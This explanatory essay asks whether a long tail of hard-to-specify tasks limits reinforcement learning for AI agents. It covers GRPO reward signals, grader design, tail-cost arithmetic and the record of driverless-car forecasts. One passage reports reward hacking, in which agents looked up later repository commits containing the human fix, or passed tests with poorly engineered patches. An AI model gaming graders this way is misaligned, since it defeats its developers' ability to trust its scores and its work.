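# Does the long tail of hard-to-specify tasks limit reinforcement learning for general agents?

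## How agents are trained by reward, and what a long tail does to cost

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by trial and reward. The model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies now rely on RL to train agents, which are models that carry out a job over many steps by running code, editing files or clicking through websites. For each task, somebody has to supply an environment for the agent to act in and a way to score the result. Whether this requirement limits how capable agents can become is an open question, and people ask it mainly because of driverless cars. Those cars performed impressively in early demonstrations, but their developers then spent more than a decade on rare situations. Some people expect the same of general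 agents, with each gain in reliability taking more environments and harder scoring than the last. The answer depends on whether each gain really does take more work, and on how far training on some tasks removes the need to train on others.

### One bug, many attempts

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and startups for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, explain the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with examples such as fixing a bug in an open-source program. The environment is the setting the agent acts in, including the actions it can take and what they change. In this example, it is a copy of the code repository from before the repair, plus an operating system and tools to work on the code. A task is one objective in that environment, such as fixing this bug, together with a grader, which is whatever assigns the reward. Here the grader is a set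 of automated tests. A rollout is one complete attempt by the agent, from reading the bug report to submitting a patch.

Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook about training runs on one or a few processors, sets up the loop with a real GitHub issue, a sealed sandbox, and a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not. A reward that comes from an exact check, such as unit tests or a known answer, is called a verifiable reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical figures of 8 to 16 attempts per issue and 15 to 50 actions per attempt. At industrial scale, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100 million attempts (rollouts) in four weeks of training.

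The model learns from comparisons among its own attempts, so nobody has to show it a correct patch. The standard method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Suppose the model tries to fix the bug eight times and two patches pass. GRPO takes each attempt's score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the attempt's "advantage". Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the text the model produced in passing attempts more likely and the text it produced in failing attempts less likely. This is crude, since the same advantage applies to every word and command in an attempt. If a successful attempt opened three irrelevant files before reaching the fix, the update also reinforces opening those files.

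When all eight patches pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the weights do not change. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, with k passes in G attempts, the update equals the contrast between passing and failing attempts multiplied by √(k(G−k))/G. With eight attempts, this multiplier peaks at 0.5 when four pass. It is 0.33 when one passes and zero when none or all pass.

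Groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails are common. If the model solves a task with probability p, all G attempts have the same result with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. For a task it solves one time in twenty, this happens with eight attempts about 66% of the time, and the developer has paid for eight rollouts that give no training signal. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that comes with the solve rates of a small language model. At eight attempts per problem, 44% of the problems would give no signal. At 64 attempts, 17% still would. The one-in-twenty task gives no signal only about 4% of the time at 64 attempts, but a task the model never solves gives none however many attempts it makes.

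Developers therefore look for tasks of a particular difficulty. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one suggested discarding a task once the pass rate reached about 70%. *Aperture*, the method in *Where Groups Split* (2026), reduces waste without changing GRPO by favouring problems likely to produce mixed results. GRPO gets no signal when every attempt in a group has the same result, because it compares the attempts with one another. Other methods can still learn when every attempt succeeds. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes training that uses a model's successful attempts as its teacher, so a group of eight passes is useful, but a group of eight failures is not because it contains no success to learn from.

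Tasks therefore become less useful for training as a model masters them, which adds to the cost. In a simulated training run by Bay and Yearick, the share of silent groups climbed towards one as the simulated model mastered its problems. A developer who wants to keep improving a model has to keep finding tasks near the limit of its ability.

### Building the environment, and saying what counts as success

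People often use "hard to specify" to cover two difficulties, though a job can be hard in one respect and easy in the other. The first is building an environment that reproduces enough of the world for the agent's actions to have realistic effects. The second is defining success, which requires a grader that gives high scores only to work the developer would accept.

In one example from Barber and Denain, the agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on a copy of the Airbnb website. Somebody must build the site, with plausible listings, prices and working filters, but grading is trivial because the developer knows which listing is cheapest. Making slides from a written brief needs only ordinary office software as the environment, but it is harder to grade because no exact check separates a good set of slides from a poor one. The developer instead uses a rubric,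 a written list of criteria that a person or another model applies to work with no single right answer.

Bug fixing looks easy on both counts because the repository already exists and the tests often do too, which is one reason laboratories started with code. The grader still needs care. Reflection AI keeps a task only if the tests fail before the reference repair and pass after it, but this check can miss problems with the prompt. If the tests call a function by a name the prompt never mentions, the agent can act sensibly in a working environment and score zero. The opposite error is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. One researcher told Barber and Denain about models that looked up the repository's later commits, which contained the human repair. Another pointed out that many patches pass the same tests even though some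 are much better engineered than others, a difference the tests don't measure.

A company with an excellent driving simulator can still struggle to define correct driving. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether that is correct depends on how much danger it creates for people nearby, and on whether the written specification forbids it outright. The paper replaces verifying correctness with estimating the probability that a continuous measure of safety will fall below a threshold.

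The distinction matters for cost because the two difficulties have different remedies. A model that writes software can make it cheaper to build a copy of a website, but it does not necessarily make anyone surer what a good slide deck is.

### The arithmetic of the tail

A long tail consists of many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of the situations a system encounters. To see how it affects cost, suppose that a system succeeds on every kind of situation its developer has covered and fails on all others. Suppose too that the developer covers the most common kinds first, and that each fix covers exactly one kind. The failure rate is then the combined frequency of the kinds not yet covered. These assumptions are too simple, and the later ones will have to be dropped, but they make the effect of the tail's shape easy to see.

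It helps to count progress in nines. A nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, as from 90% success to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%. The unit suits agents because their jobs have many steps. An agent that gets each of fifty actions right 99% of the time, with no chance to recover from a mistake, finishes about 61% of its jobs. At 99.9% per action it finishes about 95%. (Real agents do recover from many of their mistakes, so the true penalty is smaller.)

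In the gentlest case, the kinds become rarer geometrically, each 0.99 times as common as the last. Every fix then removes 1% of the remaining failures. Since 0.99^229 is almost exactly 0.1, each additional nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in failures, takes about 229 fixes. Andrej Karpathy, who once led the computer-vision team for Tesla's Autopilot, has described driving in much the same way, with each nine taking a constant amount of work.

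Suppose instead that the frequency of the i-th kind is proportional to i^-2, so that the tenth kind is a hundredth as common as the first. After a developer covers n kinds, the remaining failures shrink only in proportion to 1/n, so cutting them tenfold requires covering ten times as many kinds. If the frequency is proportional to i^-1.5, the remaining failures shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and each tenfold cut requires covering a hundred times as many. The table gives the approximate total number of kinds a developer must cover to reach each level of success.

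| Frequency of the i-th kind | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 times the kind before | 229 | 458 | 687 | 916 |
| Proportional to i^-2 | 6 | 61 | 608 | 6,079 |
| Proportional to i^-1.5 | 59 | 5,861 | 586,000 | 59 million |

With these particular numbers, the heavy tails reach 90% sooner than the gentle one (first column), because a few very common kinds account for most of what happens. The i^-2 case needs only six fixes. Fast early progress is therefore weak evidence about how much work the rest will take, and it is compatible with even the worst row of the table.

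Leaving out the unit also causes much confusion. Marginal cost is the cost of the next unit of improvement, and how it changes depends on whether that unit is a percentage point or a nine. In the geometric case, the first 229 fixes add 90 percentage points, or about 2.5 fixes per point. The next 229 add nine points, at about 25 fixes per point, and the 229 after that add nine-tenths of a point, at about 254 fixes per point. The cost per point rises a hundredfold, while each nine still takes 229 fixes. A rising cost per nine would therefore show that a company faces a heavy tail, but a rising cost per point on some test would not, since that happens in the geometric case too.

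If frequencies are proportional to i^-β, with β above 1, the failures remaining after n fixes scale as n^(1−β), so each additional nine multiplies the number of kinds that must be fixed by 10^(1/(β−1)). Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), who run research at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, start from the same rule in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* and reach a harsher conclusion. They consider a system that learns from a random stream of examples instead of from fixes chosen one by one. If β = 2, a tenfold cut in failures means learning kinds that are a hundred times rarer, so the system needs a hundred times as much driving just to encounter them. In their model, it needs still more data because the common examples interfere with learning the rare ones. Several actions may be right in an ordinary traffic scene while the data show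 only one, and this mismatch adds random noise to the weights. The useful signal from a rare kind grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the accumulated noise grows as its square root. The data required therefore rise with the square of the rarity, so one more nine takes ten thousand times as much data.

That result holds for a deliberately simple network with one hidden layer, trained on data in which 90% of the examples are of one common type with two equally correct answers. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that real systems do worse. They also note that β = 1.25 would match the slow rate at which language models improve with more data. At that value, each additional nine of reliability would take ten thousand times as many kinds of example, and the total number of examples would grow even more. But they infer this value from learning curves, not from a count of driving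 situations. In RL, a developer who knows that a rare situation exists can build a task for it and train on it as often as necessary, without waiting for it to come up. The remaining cost is in finding out about the situation, building the task and grading it.

### Koopman's heavy tail

In driving safety, this line of reasoning comes from Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that a heavy-tailed distribution of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing failures as they occur. He quantified the warning in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop in October 2018.

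Koopman started with a test programme of a billion miles, roughly what it would take to show that a car has a critical mishap only once in 100 million miles. That is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. In both of his examples, the car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. Over a billion miles of testing, engineers will see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 100 billion miles. The engineers will then see only about 1% of the kinds in a billion miles, and fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

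The car's record at the start would look the same in both cases. In the second case, even if seeing each kind of surprise once were always enough to fix it permanently, cutting the surprises tenfold would take about 230 billion miles, because the engineers would have to wait for 90% of the kinds to appear. The table above let the developer work through a known list of kinds in order, but in Koopman's argument nobody has that list. His *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020) describes a self-driving test vehicle that misjudged its distance from kangaroos in Australia because its software assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground. A billion simulated miles without kangaroos would never have exposed the error.

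The two examples prove that a long tail can defeat the method of driving and fixing, but they do not show that roads have such a tail. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the next slide. He has since grown firmer. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and William Widen write that the chance of substantial risk remaining after deployment "cannot be ignored". In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he says the companies have learned, after spending some tens of billions of dollars, that there are too many edge cases to catch them all. By his own account, though, the test is whether engineers can catch enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk.

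How many that is depends on what happens when the system fails, so the same tail can be tolerable in a system that assists a person but ruinous in one that replaces them. Koopman observes in the 2020 piece that a device that saves a human driver from nine mistakes in ten is a clear gain, provided it does no harm the tenth time, whereas a driverless car has to be right far more often than nine times in ten.

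### What can offset the tail

In the table, every fix is assumed to cost the same and to cover only one kind of situation. If some fixes cost less or cover several kinds, the total cost can rise more slowly, and if the differences are large enough, it can stop rising.

In the i^-2 case, going from 99% to 99.9% takes 547 new fixes, which would cost $547,000 at an invented price of $1,000 each. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% takes 5,471 fixes, which would cost about $5.5 million at the same price, but only about $547,000 if the price had dropped to $100. The cost of each added nine therefore stays the same if the price per fix falls tenfold per nine. For the heavier i^-1.5 tail, the price would have to fall a hundredfold. A developer with a fixed yearly budget whose price per fix halved every year would keep progressing in both cases, gaining a nine about every 3.3 years with the i^-2 tail and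 every 6.6 years with the i^-1.5 tail.

*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes to make fixes cheaper by automating most of the work. Its system, Meteor, examines a driving model's failures, generates a hypothesis about their common cause, searches millions of hours of recorded driving for similar scenes, creates artificial ones where the recordings run out, and checks whether the failure recurs. If it does, the scenes are added to the training data. One hypothesis was that the model failed to detect people whose legs or head were hidden behind a car bonnet or under bulky clothing. The paper concludes that the tail is huge but "enumerable" with the right tools, which almost directly contradicts Koopman's view. However, it offers only a method and some examples, with no failure rates from before and after the fixes, and it comes from the company that built the system.

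The other offset is transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that were not in the training set. People who are pessimistic about long tails usually assume there is little of it. The LessWrong essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* explicitly assumes that each rare problem is qualitatively different from the others, so patching one will not fix the rest. Human learning is a counterexample. In an interview about edge cases with Tech Brew (2026), a self-driving specialist named Olson said that a new driver gets about six hours of instruction and can then reason through situations the course never covered. The new driver also has about sixteen years of experience of the world, and a language model has its own kind of general preparation from the text it was trained on.

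The form that transfer takes matters a good deal. If every fix covered ten kinds instead of one, the developer facing the i^-2 tail would need a tenth as many fixes at every stage, but each nine would still take ten times as many fixes as the last. The saving would offset the growth from only one nine. For the number of fixes per nine to stay constant, each fix has to cover more kinds as the remaining ones get rarer. After 608 fixes in the i^-2 case, the next kind accounts for about 1/608 of the remaining failures, so a fix must cover about six kinds to remove 1% of them. After 6,079 fixes, it must cover about 61. If each fix does keep removing 1% of the remaining failures, the developer again needs 229 fixes per nine, however heavy the tail.

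Improving a general ability, such as noticing that a situation is unfamiliar and slowing down, would help with a share of all the remaining situations, however many there are. Training a car to handle kangaroos would fix only that one kind of situation. Much of the disagreement about long tails is over which of these a typical round of training resembles. Koopman warns in his recent essay that retraining on a known edge case sometimes fails to fix even that case, and he suspects that systems that learn the whole driving task from data are especially prone to this.

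The two offsets multiply. If the price per fix falls by a factor of 2.5 from one nine to the next, and each fix covers four times as many kinds, together they cancel the tenfold growth in cost under the i^-2 tail. Under the i^-1.5 tail, the cost still rises tenfold with every nine, even with the same improvements.

The cost of the next nine is therefore the number of kinds of situation it requires, multiplied by the price of a fix and divided by the number of kinds each fix covers. Each case from driving or agent training can supply evidence on one or more of these three quantities. Prices are the easiest to observe, since companies pay them. How well a fix transfers to other kinds of situation shows up only when someone tests a model on tasks it did not train on. The number of kinds that remain is the hardest to learn, because the developer sees only those that have already appeared. Koopman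 suggests watching how often new ones appear, but warns that a million miles without a surprise may only mean that the next surprise has become too expensive to find.

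## Driverless car forecasts since 2009 and what became of them

Google began developing driverless cars in 2009. When California's law on autonomous vehicles was signed in 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin expected the cars to be on the market no later than 2018. MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* noted that the technology had repeatedly been forecast to be about five years away, by Brin in 2012, Elon Musk of Tesla in 2014, and Google again in 2015. The magazine put more trust in the large carmakers, which were by then announcing their own dates.

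Carmakers' forecasts were no more accurate. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has tracked such forecasts every year since 2018, keeps a list of twenty that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counts none of those as fulfilled, even late. Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts* collects the original statements from those years with their press sources, and most of the early rows in the table below come from it.

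| Who and when | Promise | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Driverless cars on the market | 2018 | Missed. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened driverless taxi rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Andy Palmer, Nissan, 2013 | Fully autonomous cars for consumers, including in city traffic | 2020 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2014 | A car whose owner can sleep until it arrives | 2019 or 2020, plus two or three years for approval | Missed |
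| Musk, 2015 | A fully autonomous Tesla | 2018, plus one to three years for approval | Missed |
| Mark Fields, Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels or pedals for taxi fleets | 2021 | Missed. Argo AI, the startup Ford backed to build the system, closed in 2022 |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, 2017 | Fully autonomous cars on the road | 2021 | Arguably met, on a very small scale, by Waymo near Phoenix |
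| Rodney Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxi in a major US city with free choice of pick-up and destination | Not before 2032 | About eight years too pessimistic, if cars that get remote help count |
| Cruise, owned by General Motors (GM) | A driverless service in San Francisco | End of 2019 | Years late. GM suspended it in late 2023 and disbanded Cruise in December 2024 |
| Musk, April 2019 | A million Teslas that need nobody's attention | 2020 | None |
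| Musk, July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Rides in Austin with a safety monitor in the car |
| Waymo, 2025 | Five more US cities | End of 2026 | Met by April 2026 |
| Tesla, January 2026 | Robotaxis in seven more metropolitan areas | End of June 2026 | Three on time, two more in July |
| Musk, April 2026 | Robotaxis in a dozen states | End of 2026 | Two states in early December |
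| Musk, December 2026 | Unsupervised driving everywhere on Earth | 2027 | Open |

Brooks's score of zero out of eighteen depends partly on a strict definition. He holds that a car that can ask a remote employee for advice does not drive itself, so Waymo's taxis do not count. A commenter in the forum thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, posted by calvinfo, called this "heavy handed rules lawyering", and the complaint is partly fair. Huang said in October 2017 that fully autonomous cars would be on the road within four years. Three years later, people near Phoenix could ride in a car with nobody in the front seats, although Huang's listeners probably expected more than a small service in the suburbs of one city. Most of the other misses don't depend on definitions. Nissan promised a self-driving car that consumers could buy, and Ford promised a fleet without steering wheels, but neither company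 has delivered.

Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project, once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. By 2019 he was talking about 30 to 50 years, a figure that Brooks (2019) quoted as pessimism in *AGI Has Been Delayed*. According to a reader's comment under the post, Urmson had also said that small deployments would come within five years and then spread over the following 30 to 50. This may be the best forecast of the period. Five years later Waymo was carrying passengers in three cities, although Urmson had also expected tens of thousands of vehicles by then, which was far too many. Most of the forecasts in the table barely distinguish between the first working service and a service for everyone, but the gap between them has turned out to be long.

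### Tesla's bet on a general solution

Musk's forecasts have been the most frequent and among the most specific. The World Economic Forum's *When will there be a self-driving car in your driveway?* (2017) reported Tesla's plan to have a car drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of that year, which did not happen. In 2017 Musk also said that people would be able to sleep safely in their cars in about two years. At an event for investors in April 2019, he predicted that Tesla would have a million cars on the road the next year with self-driving hardware so reliable that "no one needs to pay attention". Brooks replied on Twitter that no Tesla taxis would be working without a safety driver on 31 December 2020. The investor Kai-Fu Lee also doubted the forecast. Tesla's first robotaxi pilot opened in Austin in June 2025.

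Musk was confident because he assumed that a system that learned to drive in some places could drive in others. Waymo prepares its cities one by one, with detailed maps and a period of driving with staff on board. Tesla trains a single system on video from its customers' cars and relies on cameras to interpret whatever road the car is on. Before the Austin launch, Musk described this as "a general solution that works anywhere" (Kirkham and Sriram, 2026, *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, Reuters). If he was right, the work that made the car safe in Austin would also make it safe in Phoenix, and adding a city would cost little more than the vehicles. Each fix would cover one kind of situation in every city, and few kinds would be unique to one place.

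Tesla's supervised product gives the bet some support. Full Self-Driving, which drives while a person watches, has 1.7 million paying customers, according to 刘 (2026) in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, a Chinese report on Tesla's December shareholder meeting. Nine EU countries have approved it. One system can evidently drive tolerably well in very different places. But a supervised car doesn't need to be as reliable as a driverless one, so its success in a new country is little evidence of how many unexpected local problems remain to be fixed before it can drive unsupervised.

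In July 2025, when Tesla's robotaxi service had about a dozen cars in one city, Musk told investors that it would probably reach half the US population by the end of the year, "assuming we get regulatory approvals". He also said that the service areas and the number of vehicles would grow "at a hyper-exponential rate" (Fortune, 2025). California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida were to come next, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026). By October Musk was promising 500 vehicles in Austin by the end of the year. In November he spoke instead of doubling the fleet, which Brooks calculated would mean going from 30 cars to 60. At the end of the year, paying passengers in Austin still rode with a Tesla employee in the front seat.

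Tesla moved faster in 2026 but remained well behind its own schedule. Kirkham and Sriram report that by late July its paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, including 380,000 without a monitor in the car. Waymo had passed 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March. Tesla had planned to enter seven metropolitan areas by the end of June. It had entered three of them, Dallas, Houston and Miami, and it announced Tampa and Orlando the day before its July earnings call. In several of these places the cars kept to quieter neighbourhoods outside the centre. Reuters tried the service in Dallas and Houston and found long waits and sometimes no cars.

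The executives on that call explained expansion differently from how Musk had a year earlier. Lars Moravy, who runs vehicle engineering, said that Tesla was expanding city by city because "regulatory situations are different city by city". Vaibhav Taneja, the finance chief, said the company wanted to sort out "kinks" in both software and operations in a small fleet first. The operational problems are no argument against a general driving system, since somebody has to clean, charge and retrieve the cars in each city however well they drive. The software problems are harder to reconcile with the idea, because they imply that Tesla was still discovering faults by putting cars on the road, which Koopman had warned about.

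Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, read the same numbers more hopefully, saying that the miles were growing exponentially and were merely "in the early part of the exponential". Six weeks after the July call, Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). If both figures count the same thing, the total had been doubling about once a month. On 2 December the company announced 10 million autonomous miles, which would fit the same pace, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla did not say whether this figure includes supervised driving. Mileage can also double every month because the company adds vehicles and hours, without any change in how often the cars fail.

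In October 2026 Tesla postponed unsupervised driving in customers' own cars to the second quarter of 2027. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said he was 99% confident that it would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026), and that he would be "shocked" if it did not, according to the German news agency dpa-AFX (2026). That day, Tesla's robotaxis were running in eight cities in Texas and Florida, with Las Vegas and Arizona due to follow, according to 刘. In April Musk had told investors to expect them in a dozen states by the end of the year, as the electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2026) reported at the time.

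Tesla has also begun offering individuals the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, for about $30,000 plus $300 a month. Ehsan writes that it runs only inside mapped service areas and that owners have no way to drive it elsewhere. These boundaries shorten the tail by keeping the car away from many of the situations it might otherwise meet. Waymo has relied on such boundaries from the start, and Tesla's adoption of them is better evidence of what its system can do now than any forecast.

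The new forecast could still be right. Musk's deadline was five or six years away in October 2014, and his current one is a year away. The car also now drives some passengers with nobody in the front seats, which it did not do when he made most of his earlier promises. But he has been missing his deadlines for fully autonomous driving since 2017, and the new promise covers far more territory than the ones for single American cities that Tesla missed in June.

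### Waymo's cities

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It had added San Francisco and Los Angeles by the end of 2024, and Austin and Atlanta brought the total to five metropolitan areas in 2025. Electrek counted 11 in April 2026, with 20 more announced. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 on 2 September, when Waymo began letting people in Denver, San Diego and Tampa ride. Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week.

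Counts of Waymo's open cities from late 2026 range from 13 to 15, depending on what "open" means. In September, Waymo was admitting people in the three new cities gradually from a waitlist. Waymo's *From the road* (2026), dated 14 October, announced that San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa were open to anyone with the app, but did not mention Denver. A count of cities open to everybody would therefore be lower than Compton's, while one that separates Silicon Valley from San Francisco would be higher. The most useful rule for comparing companies is to count a metropolitan area once, from the day some members of the public can ride there without an employee in the car. That gives Waymo 14 in September. The same rule lowers Tesla's count. Tesla had opened in six areas by late July, but Smart Cities Dive (2026), citing the company's second-quarter update, lists driverless rides in only four of them: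 Austin, Miami, Orlando and Tampa.

Each new city has taken Waymo less calendar time. It took about four years to go from one city to three, a year to add two more, and roughly eight months to add the next nine. The last stage, opening the service to everyone in a city, may have sped up too. If the April and September counts were made the same way, San Antonio was already among the 11 cities in April, so it waited almost six months or longer for that stage. San Diego and Tampa waited six weeks.

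It is much harder to tell whether opening a city has become cheaper, because Waymo publishes no cost per city. A company can open nine cities in a year by learning to open each one with less work, or by hiring more people and working on several at once. Waymo raised $5.6 billion for expansion before 2025 began, so the second explanation is possible. Some of the speed may also come from starting smaller. Estimates from August 2025 that Brooks reproduces put 1,700 of Waymo's roughly 1,836 vehicles in its three oldest markets, 100 in Austin and 36 in Atlanta. In those two newer cities, Waymo took bookings through Uber's app instead of building up its own customers.

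Even so, the pace is hard to reconcile with the idea that every city brings its own long list of driving problems that Waymo has to solve from scratch. If the fourteenth city had needed as much new engineering as the second, Waymo would have had to multiply its engineering effort many times over in two years. It seems more likely that most of what the cars learned in Phoenix and San Francisco carried over. Tesla's theory that driving skill is general may therefore be largely correct, even though Waymo, which prepares each city separately, has benefited more from it. The hardest test will be snow. The ten cities that Brooks expected Waymo to serve by the end of 2026 get little or none, and although Denver gets plenty, Waymo opened there only in September.

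Waymo has cut back service as well as expanding it, taking its cars off freeways in May 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks cites this withdrawal as one reason he stands by his forecast that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He reasons that Waymo would have to grow from about ten cities to 50 in a single year. Waymo was in 14 cities by September, so it would need to grow about three and a half times, which is less than he supposed. His conclusion still looks sound, because Waymo would reach only 29 cities even if it opened in every US city it had announced by April.

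### From a perfect ride to a product

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy offered an explanation for the long delay. In about 2014, a friend at Google's project took him for a drive around Palo Alto, and the car drove almost perfectly. More than a decade later, the industry was still working on the product. Karpathy said that a demonstration needs only about the first "nine" of reliability (90%), and that each additional nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. He estimated that the team at Tesla got through two or three nines in roughly five years.

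One perfect ride is weak evidence that a driverless car is safe. If a system runs for n miles without a failure, the usual statistical rule puts the upper limit on its true failure rate at about 3/n per mile, with 95% confidence. A flawless ten-mile drive is therefore compatible with a serious mistake every three or four miles. If the 380,000 miles that Tesla had driven without a monitor by July 2026 had been flawless, they would rule out anything worse than one failure in about 127,000 miles. Koopman's benchmark for a critical mishap, mentioned earlier, is one in 100 million miles.

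Suppose that the car Karpathy rode in made a serious mistake once every 100 miles. About nine in ten of its ten-mile demonstrations would then go perfectly and impress visitors. Getting from one mistake in 100 miles to one in 100 million takes six nines, or six tenfold improvements. At two or three nines every five years, that would take 10 to 15 years and finish between 2024 and 2029. The starting figure is invented, and not every serious mistake ends in a critical mishap, so the match with what happened proves nothing. But the example does show that a long delay can occur without a heavy tail, if every nine takes equal work and many nines remain.

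California's disengagement reports can be used to check whether the nines arrived at a steady rate. The state has required companies to report how often their test cars disengage, meaning that the software hands over control or the safety driver takes it. Waymo, then still part of Google, reported about 1,200 miles per disengagement in the first reporting period, which ended in November 2015. The figure was about 5,100 in 2016, 11,000 in 2018, 13,000 in 2019 and 30,000 in 2020. This was a 25-fold improvement in five years, or 1.4 nines, with the fastest gains at the beginning. Miles per disengagement then fell to about 8,000 in 2021. For 2024, the commenter in the thread posted by calvinfo gives about 10,000.

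These figures are a poor measure of Waymo's progress. They imply that it gained less than one nine in nine years and got worse after 2020, yet in that time it went from testing with safety drivers to selling driverless rides in three cities. Several faults in the measure could explain the mismatch. Companies use their own judgement about which takeovers to report. The miles are not comparable from year to year, because a company that has mastered quiet suburbs moves its testing to harder streets, newer vehicles or worse weather, and its score drops. A moment of excessive caution counts the same as a narrowly avoided crash. Driverless taxis have no safety driver to take over, so the test figures leave out the best evidence about the mature system. The same commenter puts Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, at about 28,000 miles per disengagement in 2024, nearly three times Waymo's figure, but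 Brooks, who has watched both companies' cars in San Francisco, considers Zoox a very distant second.

So the disengagement reports can neither confirm nor refute Karpathy. His claim is about the work each nine takes, and the reports contain only dates and miles, so even a perfect record of failures would not be enough to test it. If a company gains one nine every two years while its engineering budget doubles, the nines come at a steady rate but each costs more than the last. Karpathy's account is best taken as the informed estimate of someone who did the work at one company, Tesla, when its cars still needed a driver at the wheel.

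### Delays with other causes

Rare situations are only one reason the forecasts failed, though people who cite driving as a warning about long tails often blame the whole failure on them. Google's early years are the best case for studying purely technical delay, because the company had plenty of money and Arizona was willing to let it put cars on the road. Yet in May 2019, ten years after the project began, Brooks wrote that every experimental service on public roads anywhere in the world still used safety staff, and that Waymo's trial in Phoenix was open to 400 approved people.

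Some of that technical work concerned ordinary driving. In 2019 Uber was aiming for one safety-driver intervention every 13 miles and had not reached that target. A car that needs help every few miles is failing in common situations, and its developers have not yet got far enough for the long tail to matter. Brooks thought in 2019 that edge cases were holding up deployment at companies that had got further. He encountered one in November 2025 on a steep street outside his house in San Francisco. A delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot load that stuck out beyond its side, and an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past while Brooks stood in the road to block it. He writes that a human driver would have understood the scene and turned round.

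Other rare situations appear only once a fleet is large, so no amount of practice with one car would reveal them. Waymo's cars could already cross junctions where the traffic lights had failed, sometimes after requesting confirmation from a remote employee. When much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, the cars got past more than 7,000 dead signals, but they sent so many requests at once that replies were delayed and stationary cars blocked junctions.

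Regulation has caused real delay in a few places. Musk said in January 2026 that he expected Europe and China to approve Tesla's supervised system in February. In December he was still hoping for approval in China and across the EU, though the system is already in use on American roads. The evidence that regulation delayed robotaxis is weaker. Tesla opened in Tampa in July and Waymo in September, under the same local rules, so those rules cannot explain why one company had 14 cities and the other a handful. Regulatory delay is also hard to separate from technical delay, because a regulator who wants more evidence before allowing cars to run without a driver is usually asking about rare situations. Musk's early forecasts did try to separate the two by allowing one to three years for approval after the technology was finished, but the technology itself was late.

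Hardware has been the main limit on how many cars a company can run. Waymo's supply of Jaguars from the manufacturer ended in 2025, and Waymo arranged to build 2,000 more with the supplier Magna while preparing a new vehicle with the Chinese company Geely. Tesla has had to work with federal regulators on safety standards for the Cybercab. Such problems slow the spread of a working service, and would do so even if the software never encountered another unexpected situation.

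Cruise is an example of how the causes can reinforce one another. In 2019 its chief executive, Dan Ammann, postponed the San Francisco launch because the company needed many more miles of testing and validation, according to the market-research firm Emerj. Cruise later opened the first regular driverless service in the centre of a major US city. In 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian, and a Cruise vehicle then hit the same person and dragged them along the road. Brooks adds that the company was not entirely open about its safety problems. GM, which owned Cruise, suspended operations within weeks and gave up on the business the following year. This kind of accident is very rare, but the damage came from the injury, the loss of trust and GM's unwillingness to keep funding the company.

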